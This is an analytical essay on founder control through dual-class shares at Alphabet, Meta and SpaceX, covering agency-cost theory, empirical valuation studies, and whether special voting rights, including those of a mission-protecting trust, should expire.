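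Shareholders sued, and Google settled by agreeing to compensate holders of the new nonvoting stock if it traded too far below the voting stock during its first year. The gap was large enough that Google had to pay holders for the missing votes, but the founders kept the control that the plaintiffs had objected to.

On June 2, 2026, Alphabet's voting Class A shares closed at $361.85 and its nonvoting Class C shares at $358.39, a gap of less than 1%. Both classes are shares in the same founder-controlled company, and a Class A vote cannot change any result on which Page and Brin agree, so investors have little reason to pay extra for one. The small gap therefore doesn't show that investors think founder control is harmless.

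### Zuckerberg's majority at Meta

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8% of the votes and 99.8% of the ten-vote Class B shares as of April 2026. He can therefore win a majority shareholder vote on his own, although he owns only about 13.5% of the company.

In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, also planned a class of non-voting shares, which would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his wealth and still control the company. Shareholders sued Facebook too, and it withdrew the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial. Because Google had settled and Facebook withdrew, neither case produced a ruling on whether a founder may use his votes to approve such a plan.

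The withdrawal left Zuckerberg limited in how many shares he can sell without losing his voting majority, a limit that Google's founders have largely avoided. If the shares he sold became ordinary one-vote shares, he could sell about 110 million, nearly a third of his holding, before losing that majority. He would then own about 9% of Meta. Issuing new Class A shares to employees would reduce the number he could sell, while buybacks would increase it.

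Zuckerberg can keep the votes attached to shares he gives to philanthropy if he controls the organisation that receives them. He votes 109 million Class B shares through CZI Holdings, part of the philanthropic group he founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan. He also votes 639,347 Class A shares that belong to Biohub, a research organisation in which he has no financial interest.

Many younger companies have adopted unequal voting rights. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

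SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, combined two special rights when it went public in June 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Class B shares ten votes each and lets them elect a majority of the board as a separate class. A later *S-1/A* put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82%. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in particular to the right to elect directors, and pointed out that Class B would elect 51% of them as long as a single Class B share existed (CII, 2026). Musk could therefore lose his majority of the general vote and still choose most of the board, which Zuckerberg could not do.

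### How outside shareholders vote

A pension plan run by NorthStar Asset Management regularly asks Alphabet and Meta to phase in one vote per share over about seven years. Both requests failed in 2026, as they were bound to. Neither company publishes results by share class, so observers have to estimate how outside shareholders voted.

At Alphabet, the proposal won 31.1% of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the results, estimates support at 95.9% excluding Class B votes, assuming every Class B holder voted with the board. If only the directors and executives voted with the board, and all other Class B holders supported the proposal, I calculate that about 80% of the Class A votes would still have been in favour.

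Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows a similar result, with about 1.31 billion votes for equal voting and 3.65 billion against, but Class B shares accounted for 3.42 billion of the votes at the meeting. Without Zuckerberg's votes, support was 85.2%, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Low turnout does not explain that level of support, because the votes in favour equalled about 60% of all Class A shares in existence.

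The same calculation is possible for other proposals at the two meetings.

| 2026 shareholder proposal | Support, all votes | Estimated support, outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31% | 96% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9% | 29% |
| Alphabet: formal oversight of AI by a board committee | 4% | 12% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26% | 85% |
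| Meta: report on human rights checks | 4% | 14% |
| Meta: report on tying executive pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |

Outside shareholders clearly want equal votes, but most seem to want the power to remove a founder without wishing to use it yet. Without Class B votes, Page and Brin would each still have won re-election to Alphabet's board with about 93% or 94% of the vote, and Zuckerberg would have won re-election to Meta's with about 79%.

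Outside shareholders disagreed more sharply with Alphabet's board over executive pay. The company's pay programme passed with 81% of the vote, but only an estimated 41% of outside votes supported it. Alphabet holds that vote every three years, so the next one is in 2029.

Even a majority vote for equal voting would not impose it, because NorthStar's proposals are only requests to the board. Under section 242(b)(2) of the DGCL, a charter amendment removing the extra votes would also need the approval of the Class B holders, voting separately. Page and Brin own 89.4% of that class at Alphabet, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of it at Meta.

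### What the control has protected

The Google founders' best evidence for founder control is a set of products that took years to pay off. They wrote in 2012 that the first Android phone took more than three years to ship, and that the system needed another three to reach critical mass. They also cited YouTube and the Chrome browser. Alphabet still makes such bets. Its "Other Bets", which include self-driving taxis, lost $7.5 billion on revenue of $1.5 billion in 2025, while the whole company earned $132 billion.

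It is hard to know how much Google's long-term projects depended on its founders' voting control. A company that profitable could have afforded the same projects without special voting shares, and Amazon and Microsoft have made very long-term investments with one vote per share. The later evidence on dual-class companies as a group is a better test than the record of one exceptionally successful company.

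Meta is a clearer case of a founder spending money over investors' objections. In 2025 it devoted 18% of its costs, or about $21 billion, to Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, and it also spent heavily on AI. According to NorthStar's proposal, Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025, when investors were alarmed by that spending. At a company with ordinary shares, a fall of that size might have brought a campaign to replace directors, but nobody could win such a campaign against Zuckerberg.

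Zuckerberg kept spending, and Meta (2026) reported that costs in the first quarter of 2026 were 35% higher than a year earlier, while revenue rose 33%. He said the company was on track to deliver "personal superintelligence to billions of people".

Defenders of founder control would say it exists to let a founder keep funding a new technology, which often looks wasteful before it works. Meta's board argues that the structure lets managers concentrate on the company's mission and long-term success while independent directors oversee them. Critics reply that Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect or remove all of those directors. They also point out that he controls how the company spends shareholders' money while bearing about 13.5% of any loss.

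I find the founders' case fairly persuasive as an argument for patience, but much less persuasive as an argument for protecting a mission. Meta says its mission is to build "the future of human connection" and the technology behind it. Social networks, virtual-reality headsets and an AI assistant can all fit that description, so it rules out very little that Zuckerberg might want to do.

Meta's more specific principles leave Zuckerberg just as free, because they include giving people a voice and keeping people safe, which often conflict on a social network. In April 2025 Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to review its content decisions, criticised it for loosening its moderation rules "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The board has no special shares, so it can criticise a policy change but cannot vote to replace the directors responsible.

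Google's history is harder to reconcile with the argument that founder control protects a mission, because its founders made more definite promises. Their 2004 letter contained the motto "Don't be evil" and a commitment to forgo some short-term gains for the good of the world. In 2018 Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in 2025, even though Page and Brin had enough votes to replace the company's directors.

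There are respectable arguments for the change, including that democratic governments need good AI for their defence. The founders may have agreed with these arguments. But the change shows that a company can drop a promise while the people whose votes were supposed to protect it remain in control.

A group of investors led by a Canadian church pension plan complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its board committees' written duties in October 2025. They asked for formal oversight of AI and its effects on human rights. The board opposed the request, arguing that all the directors already oversaw those risks together.

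Equal votes would probably not have changed that outcome. Only about 12% of outside votes supported the request, and the proposals on human rights and child safety at Meta had similarly low support. Some investors may have disliked the wording or thought that another report would achieve little. Still, these figures weaken the case that one vote per share would make Google or Meta more faithful to a public purpose. Equal voting would make the founders answerable to investors, who have shown much more interest in their own voting rights than in either company's effect on the public.

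Both companies lack a holder of special votes who has a duty to use them for the mission. As shareholders, Page, Brin and Zuckerberg can vote for almost any policy, or change their minds about what the mission means. Google's 2004 letter asked investors to trust three men who met every day to run the company together. Neither Page nor Brin runs Google now, but together they can still elect its whole board.

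## What control without ownership costs other shareholders

If Larry Page and Sergey Brin used their control of Alphabet to benefit themselves at the company's expense, the other shareholders would bear about 88 cents of every dollar lost, because the two founders own about 12% of the stock. Economists call such a loss an agency cost. Critics of special voting shares expect agency costs to grow as the controller's stake shrinks. Researchers have looked for that effect in share prices for two decades, with mixed results.

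### The incentives of a controller with a small stake

*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, by the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2018), describes two things that usually restrain the people running a company, the risk of being replaced and their own share of any losses. Where many investors each own a little, the managers own little too, but shareholders can replace them or sell the company to somebody who will. A majority owner is safe from removal but bears more than half of the loss from every mistake. A controller with most of the votes and a small part of the equity is also safe from removal, but bears only a small part of the loss.

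Suppose a controller owns 5% of a company and is considering a project that would lose the company $100 million but earn him $6 million privately, perhaps through a contract with another business he owns. His share of the loss would be $5 million, so he would gain $1 million overall, while the other shareholders would lose $95 million. If he owned 50% of the equity, his share of the loss would be $50 million and he would be $44 million worse off, so he would drop the project.

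Bebchuk and Kastiel put this in general terms. If the controller owns a fraction α of the equity, gains B privately and costs the company ΔV, the project pays for him when

αΔV < B, which means ΔV < B/α.

With a private gain of $6 million, the results are:

| Controller's stake | Controller's net result if the company loses $100 million | Company loss at which the project stops paying for the controller |
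|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$44 million | $12 million |
| 25% | −$19 million | $24 million |
| 10% | −$4 million | $60 million |
| 5% | +$1 million | $120 million |
| 1% | +$5 million | $600 million |

The loss a controller will tolerate grows faster as the controller's stake gets smaller. Selling down from 50% to 25% raises it by $12 million, while selling down from 10% to 5% raises it by $60 million.

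The private benefit can be non-financial. A founder might stay on as chief executive when someone else would do the job better, or turn down a good takeover offer to keep his position. Courts can police a contract between the company and the controller's other business, but they rarely second-guess decisions like these.

Bebchuk and Kastiel use the term "small-minority controller" for anyone who controls a company with less than 15% of its equity, which now includes Mark Zuckerberg. Most of the dual-class companies they examined would let the controller go below 10% and keep a majority of the votes. The two founders of Snap, which owns Snapchat, held about 18% each after its 2017 listing and could have sold down to 1.4% each without losing control. The plan that Facebook abandoned that year would have let Zuckerberg fall to about 4%. (Bebchuk submitted an expert report in the lawsuit over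 that plan.)

They acknowledge one possible advantage of a small stake. An owner with a whole fortune in one company may be too cautious, and a controller with less at risk may take chances that diversified investors would welcome. They think the costs outweigh this advantage.

### A vision that investors do not share

Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, give a different account of why founders want control. A founder may sincerely believe in a strategy that investors cannot yet value, and control lets the founder pursue it without convincing them first. Goshen and Hamdani use "vision" to mean any strategy that the founder genuinely expects to earn more than the market return. If the strategy works, every share gains equally, so the founder profits by making the company more valuable rather than by taking a larger part of it.

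Suppose the project in the example will either raise or lower the company's value by $100 million. The founder expects it to succeed and investors expect it to fail. Investors who can dismiss the founder will stop the project, which will cost them $95 million if the founder was right. Goshen and Hamdani therefore want the law to protect a controller's freedom to manage as well as the minority's right not to be cheated.

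Outsiders can't easily tell whether a founder is pursuing a vision or a private benefit, and sometimes the founder can't either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) points out that a costly and fanciful plan may increase a founder's personal importance while exposing the company to too much risk.

The size of the founder's stake gives investors some help. If the founder thinks the project will succeed with probability p, and collects $6 million privately either way, his expected gain in millions of dollars is

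6 + 100α(2p − 1).

A founder who holds half the equity goes ahead with the project only if he puts its chance of success above 44%, while the other shareholders want a chance better than 50%. If he holds 13.5%, about Zuckerberg's stake in Meta, anything above 28% is enough. If he holds 5%, he profits even if he is certain that the project will fail. Keeping a large stake therefore gives the other shareholders a reason to take the founder's confidence seriously, and selling shares weakens that reason.

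*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019; working paper revised August 2026) argues that private benefits can even help other shareholders at first. In the model, the founder does the hard work early and enjoys the rewards of control later. If shareholders could dismiss the founder once the work was done, the founder would expect this and work less. Secure control solves that problem, but the founder takes more for himself over time. A dual-class company should therefore be worth more than a comparable single-class company when it is young, and less when it is old.

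### Share values over a company's life

The early studies mostly looked at averages across companies of all ages. In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders at these companies held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. They compared insiders' holdings with Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of its assets. This ratio rose with insiders' equity and fell with their votes, as Bebchuk and Kastiel would predict.

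Companies choose their share structures, however, so a low value might have some other cause. Gompers and his co-authors tried to address this with instruments, which are traits that predict whether a company has two classes of shares but should not otherwise affect its value. One was whether the company was named after a person. The estimates stayed about the same size but became statistically weaker.

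In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) doubt that this instrument works, because when a company is named after someone, that person or their family is often still around and can affect its value directly. They conclude that the benefit of insiders' equity held up under every method, but the separate harm from insiders' votes did not.

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) followed 503 dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003 to find how shareholders might lose money. It measured the ratio of insiders' share of the votes to their share of the equity, which averaged 2.2. At companies with higher ratios, chief executives earned more and large capital projects added less to shareholders' wealth. The stock market also reacted worse to these companies' acquisitions, and managers were less likely to abandon an acquisition after a bad reaction.

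They found that each one-point rise in the ratio reduced the value shareholders placed on an extra dollar of company cash by about four cents. The effect is modest and narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The ratio rises both when insiders gain votes and when they sell equity, so these results cannot separate the two causes.

Later research also considered the company's age. In *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 dual-class companies that went public between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies of similar industry, size and profitability. Adams and Ferreira report that average q at the end of the year of listing was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for their matches, a premium of about 14%. They also report that some premium remained through the sixth year, followed by a discount of about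 0.2 from the seventh.

The premium at listing appeared only at dual-class companies whose founder-managers were younger than 49, the sample median. Over the next eight years, insiders' average equity stake fell from 44% to 34%, while the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount appeared mainly at companies where that gap had widened. These results fit both sides of the argument, because investors seem willing to pay more for a young founder's vision and less once the founder has sold part of their stake.

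Kim and his co-authors also followed companies that changed their share structure. Between 1971 and 2022, about 230 switched from one class to two, and about 350 switched from two to one. In the year a company switched to two classes, its q rose by 0.21 relative to companies that kept one class. Most of the gain lasted five years, but almost none of it remained by the tenth. The companies' patent output stayed higher throughout, which Kim and his co-authors interpret as a sign of the founder's effort.

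When companies no more than 12 years old announced a switch to two share classes, their shares rose by 2.9% on average, after adjusting for market movements. The average change at older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower. This evidence that the benefit fades as companies age is the main empirical support for sunset clauses, charter terms that end special votes at a set date or event.

### Two sets of returns that disagree

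Jay Ritter of the University of Florida keeps the standard count of American initial public offerings (IPOs). In 2004, when Google listed, 12 of 173 companies went public with two or more classes of shares. In 2025, 37 of 90 did, or 41%. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) also calculates three-year returns for investors who bought at the end of the first day's trading.

| IPOs from 1980 to 2024 | Average three-year return | Difference from similar listed companies, in percentage points |
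|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 42.7% | +18.6 |
| Technology, single-class | 19.7% | −2.4 |
| Other industries, dual-class | 22.9% | −12.1 |
| Other industries, single-class | 17.0% | −13.8 |

Buyers of dual-class technology companies earned good returns. In other industries, share structure made little difference to returns once Ritter compared each company with others of similar size and valuation.

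The index company MSCI reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026), which covers the 63 American companies that raised at least $1 billion when they listed between 2011 and 2021. Through 2025, the median company with unequal votes trailed the American market by 22.4 percentage points a year, compared with 16 for the median single-class company. Among companies with full price records, 79% of those with unequal votes fell more than 70% from their peak at some point, compared with 50% of the others. The gap widened when MSCI compared each company with its own sector, so differences between industries did not explain it.

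Ritter reports averages and MSCI reports medians, and a few enormous successes can raise an average without raising the median. The two results could both be right if founders with secure control take bigger risks, as Goshen and Hamdani's theory might imply. But the samples are too different to settle the matter. Ritter's figures cover 924 dual-class companies over 45 years, while MSCI had only 30 companies in each group, all of them very large, and most of those with several share classes had listed between 2019 and 2021.

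Returns are also a poor measure of agency costs. If investors expect a founder to waste money, they pay less for the shares at the start and can then earn a normal return. Adams and Ferreira describe a 2008 study by Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter that found this pattern among IPOs of the 1990s. Shares in dual-class companies sold at lower multiples of earnings, but their later returns were not unusually low.

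If investors pay less for shares because the founders hold special votes, the founders bear the expected cost themselves when they sell. This is a decent answer to the complaint that special votes cheat outside investors, but it doesn't cover changes made after the investors have bought, such as Google's creation of non-voting shares eight years after listing.

### What selection leaves unsettled

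Founders can give themselves special votes and still attract investors only if investors badly want to own the company. In a 2022 study of nearly 6,000 IPOs, Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov found that founders were more likely to secure control when private capital was plentiful and they had less need of the stock market. A company with that much bargaining power would probably command a high price under any voting structure, so the premium at listing may partly reflect demand for the company itself.

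Family ownership also makes the effect of unequal votes hard to isolate. In a sample of large American companies from 2001 to 2017, founding families held the special class at 89% of the dual-class companies. A comparison with ordinary companies therefore combines the effects of family control and unequal votes.

Studying companies that switch removes some of these difficulties, because each company can be compared with itself before the switch. Kim and his co-authors also found that the switching companies had previously followed the same trend as the others. They argue that if the founders who chose two classes were those who expected to take little for themselves, they should also have put in less effort, but the patent figures suggest the opposite. This is the best evidence so far that unequal votes themselves change what a company does. Still, founders choose when to switch, and one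 who foresees a run of good inventions might secure control first. The company's value and patents would then rise for a reason that outsiders could not observe in advance.

No study of listed companies can include the founders who would have refused to list without control. Without a dual-class structure, their companies may stay private, and ordinary investors could not buy shares in them.

### Managers, controllers and missions

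Adams and Ferreira found no statistically significant difference between how long chief executives last at dual-class and single-class companies. Critics often say that special shares entrench managers, protecting them from removal whether or not they do the job well, which should make chief executives last longer at dual-class companies. The study covered 3,290 companies that went public between 2000 and 2025, of which 466 were dual-class. Over the ten years after listing, the chief executive in place at the IPO could expect to serve 6.24 years at a dual-class company and 6.53 at a single-class one. Founders served about 1.1 years longer than other chief executives, but founders at dual-class companies did not clearly outlast founders elsewhere.

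A 2025 study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, which Adams and Ferreira discuss, found that chief executives lasted longer at dual-class companies, but only because fewer of those companies were taken over. The study compared 79 dual-class companies that had venture-capital backing with similar single-class companies. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the single-class ones. Chief executives left for other reasons at the same rate in both groups, between 7% and 8% a year.

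The claim about managers looks weak, at least for chief executives. But a chief executive's tenure is a poor measure of how secure the controller is. Page and Brin gave up running Google and kept their votes, and a controller can dismiss a hired chief executive more easily than thousands of scattered shareholders can. Controllers themselves are very secure. Only about 18% of the dual-class companies that Cremers and his co-authors studied moved to a single class within nine years of listing.

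The takeover figures are encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a company independent, but they come from a small sample of 79 companies, and a controller can still choose to sell. Another study in Adams and Ferreira's survey followed 142 companies that switched to two share classes between 1978 and 1998. Buyers had acquired about half of them by 2004, the same rate as for comparable single-class companies. A mission holder who wants to prevent a sale therefore needs limits on its own freedom to sell, such as those the New York Times family accepted in 1986.

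These studies measure share prices, profits, pay, patents and time in office, but none measures whether a company kept to its purpose. On most of those measures, a newspaper owner who keeps a loss-making foreign bureau looks the same as one who buys a private jet with the company's money, because both make the shares less valuable.

Bebchuk and Kastiel's inequality also doesn't distinguish selfishness from devotion to the mission, since B can stand for the jet or for the bureau. An owner who personally values the bureau at $6 million a year and holds 5% of the company will keep it until it costs the company $120 million a year. With 50%, the same owner would close it at $12 million. A small stake makes a controller more willing to impose costs on the company, whether for personal benefit or for the mission, and investors can't tell which from a fall in the share price.

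Most of the evidence concerns founders and families with supervoting shares, rather than independent bodies that elect directors. *How are U.S. Family Firms Controlled?* found that dual-class stock, extra board seats and voting agreements each affected a company's value differently. Results for a founder's shares with ten votes each may not apply to a trust with one share and the right to elect the board.

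### A trustee with no financial stake

A trustee whose share earns no dividends and no part of a sale price has an α of zero. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's trust holds such a share, with no expiry date. The company's seven founders also control a share without economic rights, but they each own about 240 million ordinary shares, so a bad decision would cost them a lot of money.

If the trustee has no private interest either, both sides of the inequality are zero, and the trustee has no financial reason to prefer one decision to another. A bidder cannot win over such a trustee by raising the price. But a trustee who is lazy, badly informed or too eager to please the managers also loses no money when the company suffers. If the trustee does have any private interest, no loss to the company can outweigh it financially.

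Joseph Danzansky came close to having control without ownership when he voted his $10 share in Giant Food for his own employment contract. He may have been the best person for the job, but the share gave him no financial reason to care whether he was.

Giving trustees ordinary shares would make them share the company's losses, but it would also reward them for approving the kind of sale they may need to refuse. A fixed fee avoids that conflict but creates a smaller one, because a trustee who wants to keep the fee has a reason not to upset whoever controls reappointment. Since pay can do little to solve this problem, the design has to rely on rules for appointment, removal and disclosure.

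Selection matters more for trustees than for a founder with a fortune in the company, because trustees must already have the knowledge and commitment when they are chosen. Managers can pick friends if they make the choice, while trustees who choose their own successors can collectively drift from the purpose with nobody to correct them. Reuters partly addresses this problem by consulting the European Court of Human Rights, which has no stake in the company, about its nomination committee.

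Removal is harder to arrange because somebody should be able to dismiss a trustee who neglects the work, but ordinary shareholders with that power could also dismiss one who blocks a profitable sale. The Ochs-Sulzberger Trust's six-vote removal rule protects an honest dissenter, but also three trustees who neglect their duty together.

Bebchuk and Kastiel want companies to disclose the controller's current equity stake and how far it could fall. For a trustee with no equity, both figures are always zero, so investors and the public need to know what the trustees earn, what other ties they have to the company, and when and why they used their powers. They also need to know about threats and private objections that a voting record would omit, such as the Reuters trustees' reported warning to Rupert Murdoch.

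## Whether special voting rights should expire

When a sunset clause takes effect, the special shares usually become ordinary one-vote shares. Investors press for these clauses because the benefits of founder control seem to fade as a company ages. That reason may not justify ending a right meant to protect a company's purpose.

### Five ways to end special votes

The simplest expiry clause sets a date. *The Problem of Sunsets* (Fisch and Solomon, 2019) found terms ranging from three years at EVO Payments to 20 years at the software company Workday. The discount-voucher company Groupon chose five years, and its special votes ended on schedule.

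Other clauses depend on the holder's stake. When Yelp went public in 2012, its charter provided for equal votes once the founders' holding fell below 10% of the company. That happened in September 2016, and the shares rose 2.6%. Fisch and Solomon cite Andrew Winden's study of 139 dual-class companies, 48 of which had a clause of this type. Just over half of those 48 used 10% as the trigger.

A clause that ends special voting rights when the holder's stake falls below 10% of the equity has little effect if the special shares have ten votes each. The holder needs more than 9.1% of the equity for a majority of the votes, so the clause removes control just before the holder would have lost it anyway. It would have more effect at a company like the games maker Zynga, whose founder, Mark Pincus, had 70 votes per share and could keep control with less than 3% of the equity.

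A clause can also end the special voting rights when the founder dies, leaves or becomes too ill to work. Lyft's charter defines disability as a permanent and total inability to work that a doctor expects to cause death within 12 months, or that has lasted or is expected to last at least 12 months. A founder who stopped running the company for any other reason would not meet that definition. Lyft also set no end date for the rights. The law firm Cravath quotes a letter in which institutional investors told the board they were "alarmed" and asked for an end date.

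Only 48 of the companies Winden studied had a clause covering death, incapacity or departure. CBS and Viacom had no such clause, and Sumner Redstone still controlled both at 95, when he reportedly could no longer speak coherently. His daughter Shari tried to use his votes, both boards resisted, and both chief executives left after expensive fights.

Under a transfer clause, shares lose their extra votes when they change hands, as Google's Class B shares do when their owner sells. Meta and Snap let their founders leave special shares to their heirs. Facebook's plan for non-voting shares would have taken that right away from Mark Zuckerberg, but the company withdrew the plan.

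Finally, the other shareholders can vote on whether to extend the special rights. Companies have mostly extended them by amending the charter as the expiry date approached. Minerva Analytics' *The Dual-Class Debate* (2025) reports that the advertising-technology company The Trade Desk and the money-transfer company Wise each combined an extension with an unrelated proposal, so shareholders who wanted that proposal had to accept the extension too.

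Delaware courts have often reviewed extensions of special voting rights under a demanding test called entire fairness, which usually requires the controller to prove that the process and the terms were fair. But in a case about The Trade Desk, the Court of Chancery deferred to the company because it had met the conditions for lighter review, which include approval by independent directors and by a majority of the other shareholders.

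In *Extending Dual-Class Stock*, Berger, Fisch and Solomon (2023) prefer that the original charter set the terms for any extension, so that investors know them before they buy. If an extension follows those terms, they want courts to exempt it from entire fairness review. Some proponents of this argument have clients with an interest in it. Berger (2019), for example, disclosed that his law firm represented Alphabet, Dropbox, Snap and Lyft.

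### The seven-year proposal

In October 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII) asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require every newly listed company with unequal voting rights to set a date in its charter when those rights would end. *Petition to NYSE on Multiclass Sunset Provisions* (Bertsch, Borrus and colleagues, 2018) proposed a limit of seven years. Shareholders could extend it by up to seven years at a time, only if a majority of each share class approved, with each share carrying one vote.

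This was a compromise for CII, which had previously asked the exchanges to ban such listings. It based the seven-year limit partly on research suggesting that the drawbacks of unequal votes begin to outweigh the benefits between five and nine years after listing. It also counted 25 American companies that had adopted simple fixed expiry dates since 2004. The average term fell from 10.3 years among companies listing in 2016 to 7.0 among those listing in 2018. Four of the 25 had already moved to equal votes without trouble.

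Robert Jackson, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had made a related argument that February. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2018), he compared 157 dual-class companies that had listed over the previous 15 years, 71 with a sunset clause and 86 without. The two groups had similar valuations for up to two years after listing. By seven years, the companies without a sunset clause traded at what Jackson called a "significant discount" to the others.

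Jackson's result is weak evidence for a fixed date. CII found only 25 companies with fixed dates, and 17 had listed since 2015, too recently to have a seventh year in his data. At most eight could have contributed to the seven-year comparison. The other companies with sunsets must have had clauses triggered by an event, such as the founder's death or a fall in the founder's stake. Founders also chose whether to accept a clause, and those who did may have been better managers or less interested in keeping control for its own sake.

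In its *Letter to Delaware State Bar Association* (2019), CII went on to propose a new section 212(f) of the DGCL that would impose the seven-year limit on listed Delaware companies. It also asked the SEC to seek the power to make exchanges require sunsets, according to IR Impact's *CII ramps up pursuit of dual-class sunsets* (2019). Neither request succeeded, and American companies can still largely decide for themselves whether special voting rights expire.

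### How a deadline changes a founder's incentives

Fisch and Solomon think a fixed date is a poor substitute for asking whether a founder is still useful. Seven years is far too long to keep a founder whose plan was bad from the start, and it may be too short if the plan is good. They cite research showing that companies took between six and 15 years to bring a cancer drug to market. Companies also don't seem to choose dates that suit their founders. Workday's founders were 71 and 46 when it listed, so its 20-year clause will expire when they are 91 and 66. R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019) also objected that CII's limit would end some founders' control too soon.

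They also worry about the years just before the deadline. Suppose a founder with two years of control left is considering a project that costs $100 million now and will return $250 million in five years, provided the next managers don't cancel it. If q is the chance that they will, the founder expects to come out ahead only when

250(1 − q) > 100, which means q < 60%.

A founder whose special voting rights expire may lose control of the company, a risk that a founder with permanent control does not face. As the expiration date approaches, the founder may therefore turn down the long-term projects that the special votes were meant to protect. The founder also has a stronger reason to send business opportunities to another company, or to sell control while a buyer will still pay extra for it.

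Some of this can happen without a deadline, since a permanent controller with a small stake can benefit at other shareholders' expense every year, indefinitely. A charter can also require a buyer to pay every shareholder the same price, which removes the reward for selling control early. Such a clause needs protection too. Delphi Financial's founder, Robert Rosenkranz, tried to use his votes to delete the company's clause before a merger, and the Court of Chancery found the attempt coercive.

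Reducing the votes gradually would help less than it might seem. A founder with 15% of the equity has a majority only while each special share carries more than about 5.7 votes. If the charter lowered the number from ten to one over several years, the founder would still lose the majority on a particular day, but would keep a large minority of the votes for a while.

Fisch and Solomon are also sceptical of renewal votes, because the shareholders who decide would gain control by refusing to renew. Suppose a founder's leadership makes a company worth 5% more, but ending the founder's control creates a 30% chance of a takeover bid at a 25% premium. The possible bid is worth 7.5% on average, which is more than 5%, so shareholders would gain by ending the founder's control even though the founder is good for the business. Fisch and Solomon also ask why investors who could not judge the founder's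 vision at listing should be able to judge it seven years later.

By then, shareholders will at least have seen how the founder performed. Fisch and Solomon accept that this is useful information but say investors can learn little from it about the founder's next idea. They would prefer companies to voluntarily adopt clauses tied to dilution, transfer, disability or departure.

These events are probably better reasons to end a founder's control than the passing of time. But Yelp's and Lyft's clauses show how much depends on the drafting, in which founders have a strong say. A founder can also avoid most of these events by keeping enough shares and staying in office. An expiry date is cruder, but it will arrive whatever the founder does, unless the other shareholders agree to move it.

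### Current practice

CII argued in 2018 that companies were already accepting short fixed terms, but few existing special shares have them. Jenkins (2025), in *Dual Class*, summarises Minerva's count of 259 American companies with unequal votes. Almost four-fifths had at least one sunset clause, and 120 had one triggered by dilution. The stated total for fixed dates is 24, but the breakdown adds up to 34, so no more than about 13% of the companies had a fixed date. Only six had one within seven years.

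This count understates how many companies adopt short terms, because a company drops out of it once its special votes expire. But MSCI looked at companies from the time they listed and also found sunsets uncommon. Most of the 33 companies with several share classes that raised at least $1 billion between 2011 and 2021 had no clause to restore equal votes over time.

Recent bills in Congress would require more disclosure about special voting rights rather than an end date for them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed the *Enhancing Multi-Class Share Disclosures Act*, which covers the documents companies send to shareholders before a vote. *Senate takes aim, gently, at tech companies’ supervoting stock* (Hoffman, 2026) describes a similar bill that senators from both parties introduced in February.

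A third bill, from Representative Sean Casten, would direct the SEC to make these companies' vote results clearer, according to *Casten Introduces Bill to Increase Transparency for Proxy Voting, Support Shareholder Rights* (2026). If companies had to publish results by share class, nobody would need to estimate how outside shareholders voted at Alphabet or Meta.

### Whether a mission holder's rights should expire

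The usual argument for expiry assumes that special votes protect a person's talent, which can fade and is lost when the person dies. Votes that protect a purpose may be needed most after that, when nobody running the company remembers the original promise and a rich buyer appears. Anthropic's charter treats the two kinds of votes differently. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' special share ends when too few of them remain involved, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

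Most sunset clauses make little sense for a trust that holds one share with no economic value.

| Clause | What it would do to the trust |
|---|---|
| Fixed date | End its protection whether or not the purpose still needs it |
| Fall in the holder's stake | Nothing useful, because the stake is zero from the start |
| Death or departure | Nothing, if new trustees replace the old ones |
| Transfer of the share | Stop the trustees from handing their power to somebody else |
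| Renewal by ordinary shareholders | Let investors remove a limit on their own power |

A fixed expiry date would also weaken the trust before the rights expired. Investors who wanted to sell the company could wait for that date, and managers who expected to answer to those investors in two years would have less reason to listen to the trustees now.

CII's proposal would probably have applied to such a trust, because it covered any structure in which a shareholder's percentage of votes differed from its percentage of equity. The trust would have needed the ordinary shareholders' consent every seven years. Those shareholders could expect a higher price for their shares if they refused, so the arrangement would be most likely to fail when a buyer was offering a lot of money to abandon the mission.

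A serious argument for expiry is that trustees can drift from the purpose, and with a permanent right there is no set time to check whether they have. The end of Adolph Ochs's first trust in 1990 provided such a time, because his heirs had to make a new decision about control of The New York Times.

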